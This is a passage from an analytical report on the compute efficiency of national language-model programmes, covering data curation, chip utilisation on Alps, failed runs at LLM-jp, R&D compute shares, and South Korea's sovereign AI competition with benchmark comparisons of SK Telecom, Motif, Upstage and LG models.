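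How much of a foreign teacher model's training compute to count depends on what a ministry wants to know. If it fears losing access to foreign models, it should count all of it, because it would have to build a replacement. If it only wants to know whether its engineers make good use of what is available, it can leave the teacher's compute out, provided the rival team had access to an equally good teacher.

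The share of synthetic text in a model's training data is a poor guide to how much its developers borrowed from other models. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which built K2-Think, also trained K2-V2, a 70B model, from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the data included roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct generated from existing documents. Mistral-7B-Instruct has a tenth of K2-V2's parameters, and a model that small can rearrange the content of a document but has little knowledge of its own to add. Even if Mistral trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took only about an eighth of the compute used for K2-V2, so including it would hardly change K2-V2's efficiency.

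*KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean-English model, also trained from scratch. About 69% of its Korean training text is synthetic, and the models that generated it included Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both likely much stronger than Mistral 7B. Even Apertus was trained on other language models' answers when its developers tuned it to people's preferences. A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit another model's parameters, but its data may still depend heavily on foreign labs.

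### Is curation a confound or the know-how itself?

Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models, along with engineering, as part of what they call "secret sauce". The case for this grouping depends partly on whether choosing data takes skill that people can't write down.

There is a good case that choosing training data takes tacit know-how. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training text. A model trained on text picked by a classifier that used Wikipedia as its example of good writing scored 35.7 on their main set of tests. The score was 41.0 when the classifier instead used instruction examples, mostly written by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Mixing Wikipedia, books and other respected sources into their best web text lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9. Few people would have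 guessed these results. The Apple team likewise observed that current methods rely largely on researchers' intuition about quality.

Teams also seem to get better at preparing data with practice. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new data recipe with the one used for the first Solar Open, published half a year earlier. When each was used to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the new recipe scored higher in every group of tests. The biggest gain was 0.216 on English coding, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because compute was equal, the comparison comes close to measuring one team's progress directly. But 60% of the new mixture is synthetic, and Upstage may have had better teacher models by then, so skill may not explain the whole gain.

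The opposing argument is that a team can use a dataset without meeting the people who made it. The laser builders whom Collins studied had to spend time with someone who owned a working laser, but a language-model team can download FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and benefit from its makers' judgement. Upstage trained one of its filters by following the FineWeb-Edu method and took another from CLIMB, a published Nvidia method. The Allen Institute drew on Li's work for OLMo 2, which outscored Apertus with less compute.

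Researchers also quickly turn intuition about data into codified methods. Li's team found its examples of good text by trial and error in 2024. A year later, the Apple team replaced that search with an automatic procedure and halved the compute needed. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that a filter trained on another model's judgements picks better text than FineWeb-Edu does, although each comparison is based on a single run.

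The second argument seems stronger for ordinary English web text. A team whose English data performs worse than FineWeb-Edu has failed to use a codified method, and it can fix that by downloading the dataset. The first argument is stronger where no public recipe fits. Li's rule of keeping 10% suited runs of about 10²² FLOP, but a national run a few hundred times larger probably needs a looser one. A Swiss team can't learn from any published dataset how strictly to filter Romansh, or what to substitute for the medical journals it may not use.

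A ministry could measure this skill separately by giving its own team and an experienced outside team the same pool of text, legal restrictions and list of permitted teacher models. Each team would choose a training set, and a third party would train a model on each with Li's fixed recipe. Money, law and training technique could then explain little of the difference in scores. One run with 7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens takes about 3,700 hours on an H100, less than a thousandth of the chip time that Apertus used, so the ministry could afford to repeat it several times.

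## Chip time, utilisation and failed runs

Two teams that train the same model on the same data get the same efficiency factor, even if one of them needs three times as many chip-hours. Slow storage, crashed machines and abandoned runs use up chip time but add nothing to the FLOP count of the final run. A comparison based on final-run FLOP therefore misses much of the skill involved in running a large machine.

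### Three ratios

Three ratios describe how a programme turns chip time into a model:

- Score per FLOP is how well the model performs for the compute in its final training run. The efficiency factor, $f$, expresses this relative to a reference developer.
- FLOP per chip-hour, $u$, is the useful arithmetic that each chip does in an hour of the final run. Comparing it with the chip's peak speed gives utilisation.
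- Final-run share, $s$, is the final run's compute as a fraction of all the compute the team used, including experiments and failures. Developers rarely count the FLOP in their experiments, so analysts usually have to work with chip-hours or spending.

If a programme uses $H$ chip-hours in total and $s$ is a share of those hours, then

$$\text{effective compute} = f \times u \times s \times H$$

Suppose two teams have equally good recipes and 10 million hours each on Nvidia H100s. The first runs its chips at 30% of peak and puts 60% of its hours into the final run, which comes to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second runs its chips at 20% of peak and puts 30% of its hours into the final run, which comes to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the usual slope of 0.79, the first team's model would score 59% where the second's scores 50%. An analyst who adjusts for training compute will find the teams equally efficient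 and conclude that the second is short of chips, although both had the same chip time.

### What Apertus got out of its chips

In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre adapted its machine, Alps, to train Apertus. On 4,096 chips, the 70-billion-parameter model processed about 723 tokens per second per chip. The arithmetic speed of each chip was therefore

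$$6 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 723 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

Alps uses Nvidia's GH200, which joins a GPU of the H100 generation to an ordinary processor. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of training speed on three supercomputers, gives the GH200's advertised 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second, so Apertus's training ran at about 31% of peak. Programs rarely reach the advertised figure. An Nvidia benchmark cited in the same study sustained 813 trillion, and Apertus's training reached 37% of that. Alps also limits each GH200 to 660 watts, which lowers the attainable speed further.

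At 723 tokens per second per chip, 15 trillion tokens take about 5.8 million chip-hours. The reported figure of just over 6 million is close to this because it leaves out failures and downtime, so the small gap is not evidence that little time was wasted. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a settled production system would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, overheads included. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers utilisation to 20%.

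Results for the successor model were similar. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that start-up, checkpointing and stalls cut the larger model's delivered speed to roughly 30% below its sustained speed.

Other developers publish enough for a rough comparison. *ALLaM* (2024) gives chip speeds for a Saudi model for Arabic and English, and *EngGPT2* (2026) gives total compute and chip-hours for a model its developers describe as sovereign. The range for Meta's largest Llama 3 model comes from *MLSYSIM* (2026), which cites Meta's report.

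| Run | Chip | FLOP per chip-hour | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, while running | GH200 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 31% |
| Apertus 70B, 90-day estimate | GH200 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all reported hours | H100 | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 1.4 to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining hours | H800 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 35% |
| ALLaM, while running | A100 | 4.9 to 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 43–54% |
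| EngGPT2, all reported hours | A100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 20% |

FLOP per chip-hour depends on the chip as well as the team. ALLaM's training run did about half as much arithmetic per chip-hour as Apertus's, but it used older A100s and a larger share of their capacity. DeepSeek's 35% utilisation overstates how efficiently it used its chips, because it did much of its training in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

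The Swiss engineers seem to have done about as well as Meta on a model of the same size. Meta's 7.0 million chip-hours for Llama 3.3 may include lost time that the Swiss figure omits. Subtracting the 7.0 million from the 39.3 million for the whole Llama 3.1 family leaves 32.3 million for the 8B and 405B models. That implies 34% utilisation, below the 38–43% that Meta reports for the 405B model, which suggests that Meta's hours do include lost time. On the 90-day estimate, Apertus would fall behind Llama 3.3. Either way, the difference is less than 1.5-fold, too small to matter beside the 41-fold spread in score per FLOP among major developers' models.

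Published utilisation figures can also differ in whether they count repeated calculations. Many teams save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Google's PaLM reached 57.8% utilisation with these repeated calculations included and 46.2% without them. The second definition is the right one here because the usual formula for training compute also excludes them.

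A low FLOP per chip-hour can reflect good judgement. Apertus ran on 4,096 chips at about 80% of the per-chip efficiency of a small job, because chips in a larger job spend more time exchanging data. The team accepted that loss to finish sooner. Japan's LLM-jp project chose a slower configuration for a 32-billion-parameter model because the fastest one kept running out of memory or hitting hardware errors. It also rejected 8-bit arithmetic after a test model came out slightly worse, accepting fewer FLOP per chip-hour to protect score per FLOP.

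### The Apertus engineering record

The Swiss team did its large-scale pretraining between March and early August 2025. In the early production runs, jobs often had to restart, and speed varied widely even though the model and its settings stayed the same.

Storage was one cause. The training text, about 63 terabytes, sat on a disk system shared with other users of Alps, so an unrelated job could slow the training. The centre moved the text to solid-state storage and kept the disks for checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from which a run can resume. Storage problems returned when the team trained the 8B model, because a smaller model processes text faster.

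Communication between chips also slowed more than it should have as the number of chips grew. The centre and its industry partners found that certain control messages were travelling in the network's default traffic class, where congestion delayed them. Fixing this required changes to libfabric, the software library that programs use to access the network.

The table sorts the main faults by where a solution could have come from. The last column is a judgement, since most fixes needed something from each source.

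| Fault | Cause | Fix | Likely source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed changed with other users' activity | Training text and small cache files on shared disks | Solid-state storage for text, local memory for caches | Documentation |
| Unstable exchanges and slow restarts | Mismatched versions of two network components | One tested set of versions | Documentation and testing |
| Too many small messages between chips | Software sent gradients in small batches | Larger batches | Documentation, once profiling had shown the problem |
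| Slow exchanges at large scale | Control messages in the wrong traffic class | Corrected libfabric | Vendor help |
| Machines crashed during long jobs | Timing defect in the Linux kernel | A workaround built into Nvidia's driver | Experience, with a public patch as a guide |
| Unpredictable speed | A driver feature flooded some processor cores with interrupts | Feature switched off until Nvidia fixed it | Experience and vendor help |
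| Chips ran out of memory | Cached files stayed in GPU memory | Clearing caches and checking memory before each job | Experience, then a new driver |
| Jobs crashed on starting | Defect in Nvidia's runtime compiler | A newer compiler in a custom software image | Experience, then a new release |

The kernel defect shows that a written fix may be of little help on its own. A developer had reported and patched the defect in 2022, but the latest kernel approved for Alps still contained it. The engineers had to work out that this bug was crashing their machines and then write a version of the fix that they could install quickly. The compiler crashes were hard to diagnose because they looked like mistakes in the training program, were difficult to reproduce in tests and became more likely as jobs grew.

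Some faults hardly exist at small scale. In reinforcement learning jobs on Alps, two processes on the same machine occasionally picked the same network port, and the job failed. Coles and colleagues put the probability at about 0.6% at small scale and 78% on 256 machines. If each machine has an independent 0.6% chance of a collision, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{256} \approx 0.79$$

A team that had only ever used a few machines would probably never have seen the problem.

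The engineers who solved these problems worked directly with the people who made the equipment. The paper has three authors from HPE, which supplied the network, and one from Nvidia. This resembles Collins's finding that laser builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser. But much of the knowledge did not stay tacit for long. Libfabric 2.2 contains the network fix, and later Nvidia releases fix the memory and compiler faults, so a new team can benefit by installing current software.

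Skill at diagnosing problems seems to stay useful longer than any particular fix. During the Apertus 1.5 campaign, training speed on 256 machines fell about tenfold, but only after the team restored a run from a checkpoint. Xu and colleagues say diagnostic work from the first campaign helped them solve this problem faster.

Hardly any of this affects Apertus's score per FLOP, because a slow disk doesn't change the calculations or the finished model. One exception was a defect in the training software that delayed some gradient calculations and destabilised training until the engineers removed it. Some of the lost hours were also unrelated to the engineers' skill. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and work related to a supercomputing prize competed for time on the machine.

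Hardware failures are normal at this scale, and a run on Alps would likely have one every few hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 2.7 hours between failures for Meta's 16,000-chip Llama 3 job. The Swiss team saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. The average crash therefore lost about 12 minutes of work, or about 800 chip-hours, not counting the time to restart.

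### Runs that had to start again

A wrong training setting can waste far more chip time than a crash. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), which hosts LLM-jp, began training a 172-billion-parameter model in April 2024. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, had appeared in the project's earlier trial of a similar-sized model (*LLM-jp*, 2024), but the full run failed for a different reason.

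AdamW, the algorithm that adjusted the parameters, calculates each step roughly as

$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\sqrt{v}$ is 10⁻⁶, an $\varepsilon$ of 10⁻⁸ barely changes the step, while an $\varepsilon$ of 10⁻⁵ makes it about 11 times smaller. NII used 10⁻⁵. In the project's tests, as Oda (2025) reports in *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, models learned about three times faster with 10⁻⁸.

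The team started the 172B model again, along with two smaller ones, and finished it in December. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* made the failed versions public, one trained on 0.7 trillion tokens and the other on 1.4 trillion. If they are two stages of one run, that run used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds of the final model's 2.2 × 10²⁴. If they were separate runs, together they used as much compute as the final run. On H100s at 30 to 40% utilisation, the smaller estimate comes to between 1.0 and 1.4 million chip-hours, or roughly $1.5 million to $4 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

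The failure also delayed the training. NEDO, the Japanese agency that published the project's results, says the plan was to train on 1.35 trillion tokens within the funded period. The team completed about 0.4 trillion and had to continue on other machines. Oda blames the $\varepsilon$ setting for delaying the whole series of models.

If NII had released the failed model as its final product, an analyst would have seen an efficiency gap of about threefold and might have attributed it to missing know-how. Because NII started again, the gap disappeared from the score per FLOP. The failure shows up only in the final-run share, which fell to at most 60%, not counting any experiments.

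According to Oda, the wrong value, 10⁻⁵, came from Meta's technical report on Llama 2. Meta's own models clearly trained well, so the report may contain an error, or the value may have worked only in combination with something that Meta left out. A more experienced team might have noticed that 10⁻⁸ was the usual choice. Other Japanese organisations had run into the same problem, and LLM-jp shared its results with them, which codified what it had learned from an expensive mistake.

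The Apertus team discarded a run too. For Apertus 1.5, it continued training the original models, and its first attempt with the 8B version had two faults. The learning rate was twice the original, which had looked good in small experiments but did not work in the real run. The data also lacked the high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code, because team members had stored the files in personal directories and nobody had a complete list. Xu and colleagues don't say how long the run lasted. The stage that replaced it took about 45,000 chip-hours, a fifth of the total for that model, so even if the failed run had gone to full length, it would have used much less chip time than NII's.

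Only the learning-rate mistake has much to do with tacit know-how, since a checklist could have prevented the missing data. If the team had released the result, both mistakes would have looked the same in an efficiency residual.

Smaller losses of chip time are easy to overlook. The Institute of Foundation Models restarted K2-V2's training from an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide loss spikes, and the published loss curve omits the training discarded in such restarts.

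### What experiments cost

Besides failed runs, the usual compute count leaves out experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on all this, using stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last row adds the Apertus 1.5 campaign, for which Xu and colleagues report 9 million allocated chip-hours and about 2 million in logged pretraining.

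| Developer | All R&D compute | Share in final runs | Other R&D compute for each unit in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 9 million chip-hours | about 22% | 3.5 |

The Apertus figure isn't fully comparable with the company figures, because its final-run hours exclude post-training, which Denain and Wu include for the companies. The company figures are also uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and excluding the family of video models it belongs to lowers the company's share to 12.2%.

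These are also shares of spending rather than FLOP, and chips are usually less busy during experiments than during final runs. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of its FLOP instead of 9.6%. The other work would still have used nearly five times as much compute as the final runs.

A low final-run share can therefore mean either waste or learning. Score per final-run FLOP reflects what the developer learned but leaves out the compute spent learning it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. By this measure, OpenAI became much more efficient between the two models, but the measure doesn't show how many experiments the improvement took.

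Suppose a leading lab gets three times as much out of each final-run operation as a national team, but puts 10% of its compute into the final run while the national team puts in 50%. Per unit of total compute, the national team is 1.7 times as efficient. The lab's threefold advantage therefore came partly from the compute it used outside the final run. This doesn't mean the national team's engineers are better, since the lab can also use what it learned from that compute in its next model.

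Followers should be able to avoid some of this expense by copying what worked for others. Denain and Wu reason that followers would then have higher final-run shares than OpenAI. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A government that wanted its team to learn by experimenting on OpenAI's scale would need a much larger budget. The final run of Apertus 70B took about 6 million chip-hours. At OpenAI's ratio of experimental to final-run compute, the experiments would take another 56 million, or 60% of what all 10,752 GH200 chips on Alps could supply in a year. At MiniMax's ratio, they would take about 20 million.

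## Repeated and parallel training runs in national programmes

If efficiency gaps come from tacit know-how, a team that keeps training models should improve faster than developers in general, because it learns from its own runs as well as from the latest papers. Teams that have similar compute and read the same papers should also get different results.

### Subtracting shared progress

The first prediction needs two models from one team. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be their scores in logits, $C_1$ and $C_2$ their training compute, and $t$ the number of years between them. With a slope of $b$ and shared progress of $p$ powers of ten a year, the team's own gain $G$ is

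$$\log_{10} G = \frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{b} - \log_{10}\frac{C_2}{C_1} - p\,t$$

Suppose a team raises its score from 50% to 60% in a year without using more compute. At the usual slope of 0.79, its efficiency has grown 3.3-fold. If shared progress is 3.5-fold a year ($p = 0.54$), it accounts for all of the team's growth, and $G$ is just under 1. If shared progress is tenfold a year, $G$ is 0.33, and the team has fallen behind the shared rate even though its model improved.

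Comparing one pair of models gives a very noisy estimate of the efficiency gain. Models from the same major developer vary in efficiency with a standard deviation of about 0.63 powers of ten, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.89. A gain would have to be about 60-fold to be two standard errors above zero. If cleaner data reduced the scatter to 0.3, as it might, the gain would still have to be sevenfold.

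A large $G$ can also come from catching up. A team that ignored some published methods in its first model and adopted them in its second will improve faster than the field, even though everything it learned was already written down.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea's sovereign AI programme is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because several teams had to train models from scratch by the same deadlines. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the government announced the competition in June 2025, received 15 applications and chose five teams that August: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained.

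For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts that all the teams shared. Each team could claim about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage did.

NC AI finished last in January 2026. The government also disqualified Naver for using image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. It decided that teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every part themselves. That rule makes the competition useful for measuring efficiency, although teams can still train on text that foreign models generated.

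Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the vacant place in February. In the second round the government supported each team with around 768 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

The third round was under way in October, with about 1,000 B200s for each team. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. The programme aimed for about 95% of the performance of leading global models, but officials now admit that this has become harder. The government has therefore planned a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil.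 frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips.

The programme has several flaws as an experiment. Motif started later than its rivals. SK Telecom and Naver brought their own chips to the first round, and large companies can add staff and money that a start-up can't. Eliminations also distort any trend, because removing a team changes the average even if no team learns anything.

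### Four models by one deadline

The first round offers little independent evidence on efficiency. SK Telecom announced in *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* that its A.X K1 scored 9.2 out of 10 on a test run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), tying with LG for the top score. Models that score this close to full marks can still differ greatly.

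The first-round models probably took similar amounts of compute to train. A.X K1 took about 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Upstage's Solar Open about 1.4 × 10²⁴. LG's model, which *K-BrowseComp* (2026) lists as K-EXAONE-236B-A23B, has 23 billion active parameters. If LG trained it on as many tokens as A.X K1, it also took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The second round has a better independent measure, because the evaluation company Artificial Analysis scored all four models on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, published the results:

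| Team | Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 |

Motif and SK Telecom also publish the inputs needed to calculate training compute. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 13.2 billion active parameters and about 12.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁴ for SK Telecom's A.X K2. If the index behaves like a percentage score with the usual slope, Motif's training was about seven times as compute-efficient as SK Telecom's.

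Both teams had access to the same published methods and used many of them. For example, both use DeepSeek's design for storing earlier text compactly. Motif also changed that design, and in a test with models of about 10 billion parameters, its version reached a given loss with 9.2% fewer tokens. That 1.1-fold gain can't account for the sevenfold gap by itself.

Motif's post-training is a more likely cause. The company trained six specialist versions of its model with reinforcement learning and a seventh on software engineering examples, then distilled all seven into one model. SK Telecom says it gave A.X K2 only limited reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. A.X K2 scored 36.0 on a test of command-line tasks, the lowest of the seven reported scores, and its developers expect more training of this kind to help. Motif's compute figure excludes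 the training of the seven versions it distilled.

Motif also loses its lead on the NIA's benchmark, which gives more weight to Korean language and culture. It scored 12.7 out of 15, while the other three teams must have averaged about 13.2, given that all four averaged 22.5 points for benchmarks overall. Users also rated Motif lowest, at 14.1 out of 25, though Kan and colleagues point out that the user tests weren't blind and that the methods were opaque.

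The ranking on the Artificial Analysis index is surprising if practice builds know-how. SK Telecom and LG had trained language models before ChatGPT appeared, whereas Motif has fewer than 30 people and released its first pretrained model, with only 2.6 billion parameters, in June 2025. But Motif grew out of Moreh, a company that makes software for AI infrastructure, so its engineers may have brought relevant experience that Motif's own record doesn't show.

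The teams got different results from roughly similar resources, as we would expect if compute efficiency reflects tacit know-how. But teams with equal skill and different priorities would also get different results. And a sevenfold gap between two single models is slightly less than one standard deviation of the difference expected from ordinary scatter.

### A.X K1 beside DeepSeek

SK Telecom compared its first model, A.X K1, with DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 continues the training of DeepSeek-V3, so it took at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much as A.X K1. All scores below come from SK Telecom. The last column adjusts for the difference in compute and, on multiple-choice tests, for guessing.

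| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 81.5 | 85.1 | 1.3 for DeepSeek |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 74.0 | 77.9 | 1.2 for DeepSeek |
| AA-LCR, questions on long documents | 36.0 | 53.3 | 4.7 for DeepSeek |
| IFBench, following instructions | 64.7 | 41.5 | 26 for A.X K1 |
| KMMLU, Korean exams, with reasoning | 80.2 | 76.5 | 3.3 for A.X K1 |
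| KMMLU, without reasoning | 73.0 | 78.7 | 1.7 for DeepSeek |

A.X K1 and DeepSeek's model are close on general knowledge and science in English. A.X K1 came out about five months later, so SK Telecom is about half as efficient as DeepSeek after adjusting for shared progress of 3.5-fold a year. That is a small gap for a model that the company built in about four months.

The two KMMLU rows compare the same models on the same exam, but the leader changes when the models answer without reasoning first. A.X K1's lead in Korean therefore depends on its reasoning training and the extra computation it uses while answering, as well as on what it learned in pretraining. SK Telecom devoted its whole reinforcement learning stage to following instructions, which is the obvious source of the model's large lead on IFBench.

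SK Telecom attributed A.X K1's weak results, especially on long documents and complex coding, mainly to its smaller pretraining run. Its next model, A.X K2, casts doubt on that explanation because it used less compute than A.X K1, and half as much as DeepSeek-V3.1, but scored 66.0 on the same long-document test.

### From A.X K1 to A.X K2

The two SK Telecom models are the best available pair for the learning test. The company trained both from scratch, about seven months apart, with the same tokenizer and 33 billion active parameters each. A.X K2 trained on fewer tokens, so its score per operation would be 1.2 times as high even if both models scored the same. SK Telecom ran both models on the tests below.

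| Test | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | Total efficiency gain | $G$, shared progress 3.5-fold a year | $G$, shared progress tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU-Lite, English | 89.5 | 89.75 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| KMMLU-Pro, Korean licensing exams | 68.9 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.4 | 85.6 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| KoBALT, Korean linguistics | 51.0 | 73.0 | 20 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite, Japanese | 68.0 | 85.75 | 35 | 17 | 9 |
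| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3 | 27.8 | 83 | 40 | 22 |

Most values of $G$ are above 1, as expected if the team learned from its first run. But they range from 0.6 to 40 at the same rate of shared progress, and none reaches the 60-fold threshold. At the 60-fold annual rate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported, shared progress alone would account for a factor of 11 over seven months, and $G$ would fall below 1 for GPQA Diamond and KMMLU-Pro too.

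The two rows for Global-MMLU-Lite are especially informative because the test has the same 400 questions in each language. A.X K2 is hardly better than A.X K1 in English but far better in Japanese. After the first round, SK Telecom said it would extend its model's support to five languages, including Japanese and Chinese, and it added a public multilingual collection to the training data. That decision probably explains much of the Japanese gain. The flat English score is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance variation between 400-question tests could double or halve the factor, and even the best rival scored only 93.5.

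For maths, the usual conversion gives an absurd efficiency gain of nearly 500,000-fold. On Apex, a set of 12 competition problems that the best models of 2025 failed to solve, A.X K1 scored 1.0 and A.X K2 scored 45.8. SK Telecom had each model try every problem eight times, so A.X K1 got one answer right out of 96.

### The same model, tested twice

SK Telecom's two reports give separate scores for A.X K1 on ten of the same tests, which shows how much the testing itself can add to an apparent gain. On seven of them, the two scores differ by less than 1.5-fold when converted to compute. The other three disagree much more:

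| Test of A.X K1 | Score in the first report | Score in the second report | Difference as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, scientific programming | 32.4 | 24.1 | 3.3 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 36.0 | 26.0 | 3.9 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom, customer service with tools | 58.1 | 86.0 | 77 |

The first τ²-Bench score appears in SK Telecom's own evaluation, and the second comes from Artificial Analysis. An analyst who compared A.X K1's score from the first report with A.X K2's 98.0 from the second would find a very large improvement, mostly because the tester changed. An independent score isn't necessarily correct, but the scores for both models need to come from the same tester and set-up.

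Artificial Analysis also scored both models on AA-Omniscience, where A.X K2 scored 39.6, up from 15.5. Two-thirds of the score is accuracy and one-third rewards a model for not making up answers, so a model can raise its score by declining more of the questions it can't answer. This behaviour is useful to a ministry, but it doesn't require better pretraining.

KS-Eval, SK Telecom's private Korean benchmark, provides the least useful evidence of learning. A.X K2 beat A.X K1 on all 26 tasks and gained between 13 and 28 points in each category. SK Telecom uses the benchmark to find weaknesses, builds training data to correct them and then runs it again. The company credits the gains to this cycle, so they partly measure how well it prepared the model for its own test.

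### What else changed between the runs

More training compute can't explain the improvement, because A.X K2's final run used about 18% less. SK Telecom had planned to use more data than before, but it ran short of compute and time and stopped the first stage after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens. The company may still have used more compute for experiments. It used 512 chips for pretraining in a round that offered around 768, which could have left some for other work.

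Better post-training probably explains a lot of A.X K2's improvement over A.X K1. Both models can reason before answering, but A.X K1's reinforcement learning covered only instruction following, while A.X K2's also covered people's preferences, tool use and safety. SK Telecom also moved some of this training into pretraining. Instruction-style examples made up 22% of A.X K2's second pretraining stage, and reasoning and agentic data made up more than 40% of its later stages. Some of this data may have given the model practice at the kinds of task in the benchmarks.

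A better score on long documents can reflect a design choice rather than skill. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on passages of up to 32,000 tokens and A.X K2 on passages of up to 128,000. The longer window would raise the score on AA-LCR, a long-document benchmark, even if the team had learned nothing new about training.

Some of the improvement came from other people's models and papers. SK Telecom used stronger open models to write synthetic data, took English text and code from newer versions of Nvidia's public Nemotron collections, and had a strong outside model supply reference answers for grading. Several of its technical changes came from recent papers, including Gated Norm, a 2026 method that limits extreme values inside the network. Gated Norm worked well enough for SK Telecom to drop the more complicated arrangement that had kept A.X K1 stable.

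Choosing among these methods still takes judgement. SK Telecom used half of its pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens. It set a separate quality threshold for each subject, raised the thresholds as training went on and relaxed them where they would have removed rare knowledge. It credits its data processing for most of the improvement in efficiency. This processing is the best candidate for learned skill in the pair, but the published scores don't isolate its effect from that of the better source data, because the two models also differ in the other ways described above.

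New staff could produce the same gain. SK Telecom didn't take the government's recruitment grant, but it could have hired people with its own money. Its second report lists 40 model, data and infrastructure engineers and marks five whose affiliation has since changed. An analyst could compare such lists between reports and follow the people who leave, to look for the kind of evidence Collins had from the laser builders. Upstage, the only team to use the grant, is worth watching for the same reason.

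During the A.X K1 project, SK Telecom learned to run each chip three times as fast in tests, going from 95 to 302 trillion operations per second, mostly by changing how it divided the model among chips. Over the whole A.X K1 run, the chips averaged about 21% of their 16-bit peak. The average for A.X K2 was only slightly higher, at about 23%, although the team was using a new type of chip and repeating more calculations to save memory. These differences in chip speed do not affect the score per operation.

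### Pairs that don't match

Apertus 1.5 continues the first Swiss training run rather than starting a second one. According to the model card for swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the team trained the 70B model on 2 trillion more tokens and the 8B model on 4 trillion more. The new data includes images and audio as well as text, and the new models can generate reasoning before an answer.

The extra tokens in Apertus 1.5 should improve its scores very little by themselves. For the 70B model, going from 15 to 17 trillion tokens adds about 0.04 logits at the usual slope, or one percentage point for a model scoring 50%. The 8B model should gain about two points. A larger gain would have to come from better data or post-training, but it couldn't show whether the team had become better at training a 70B model from the start. Apertus 1.5 builds on the first run and keeps its results, good and bad, including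 any effects of a learning rate that the team suspects was too low. A new run with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would test whether the team had improved.

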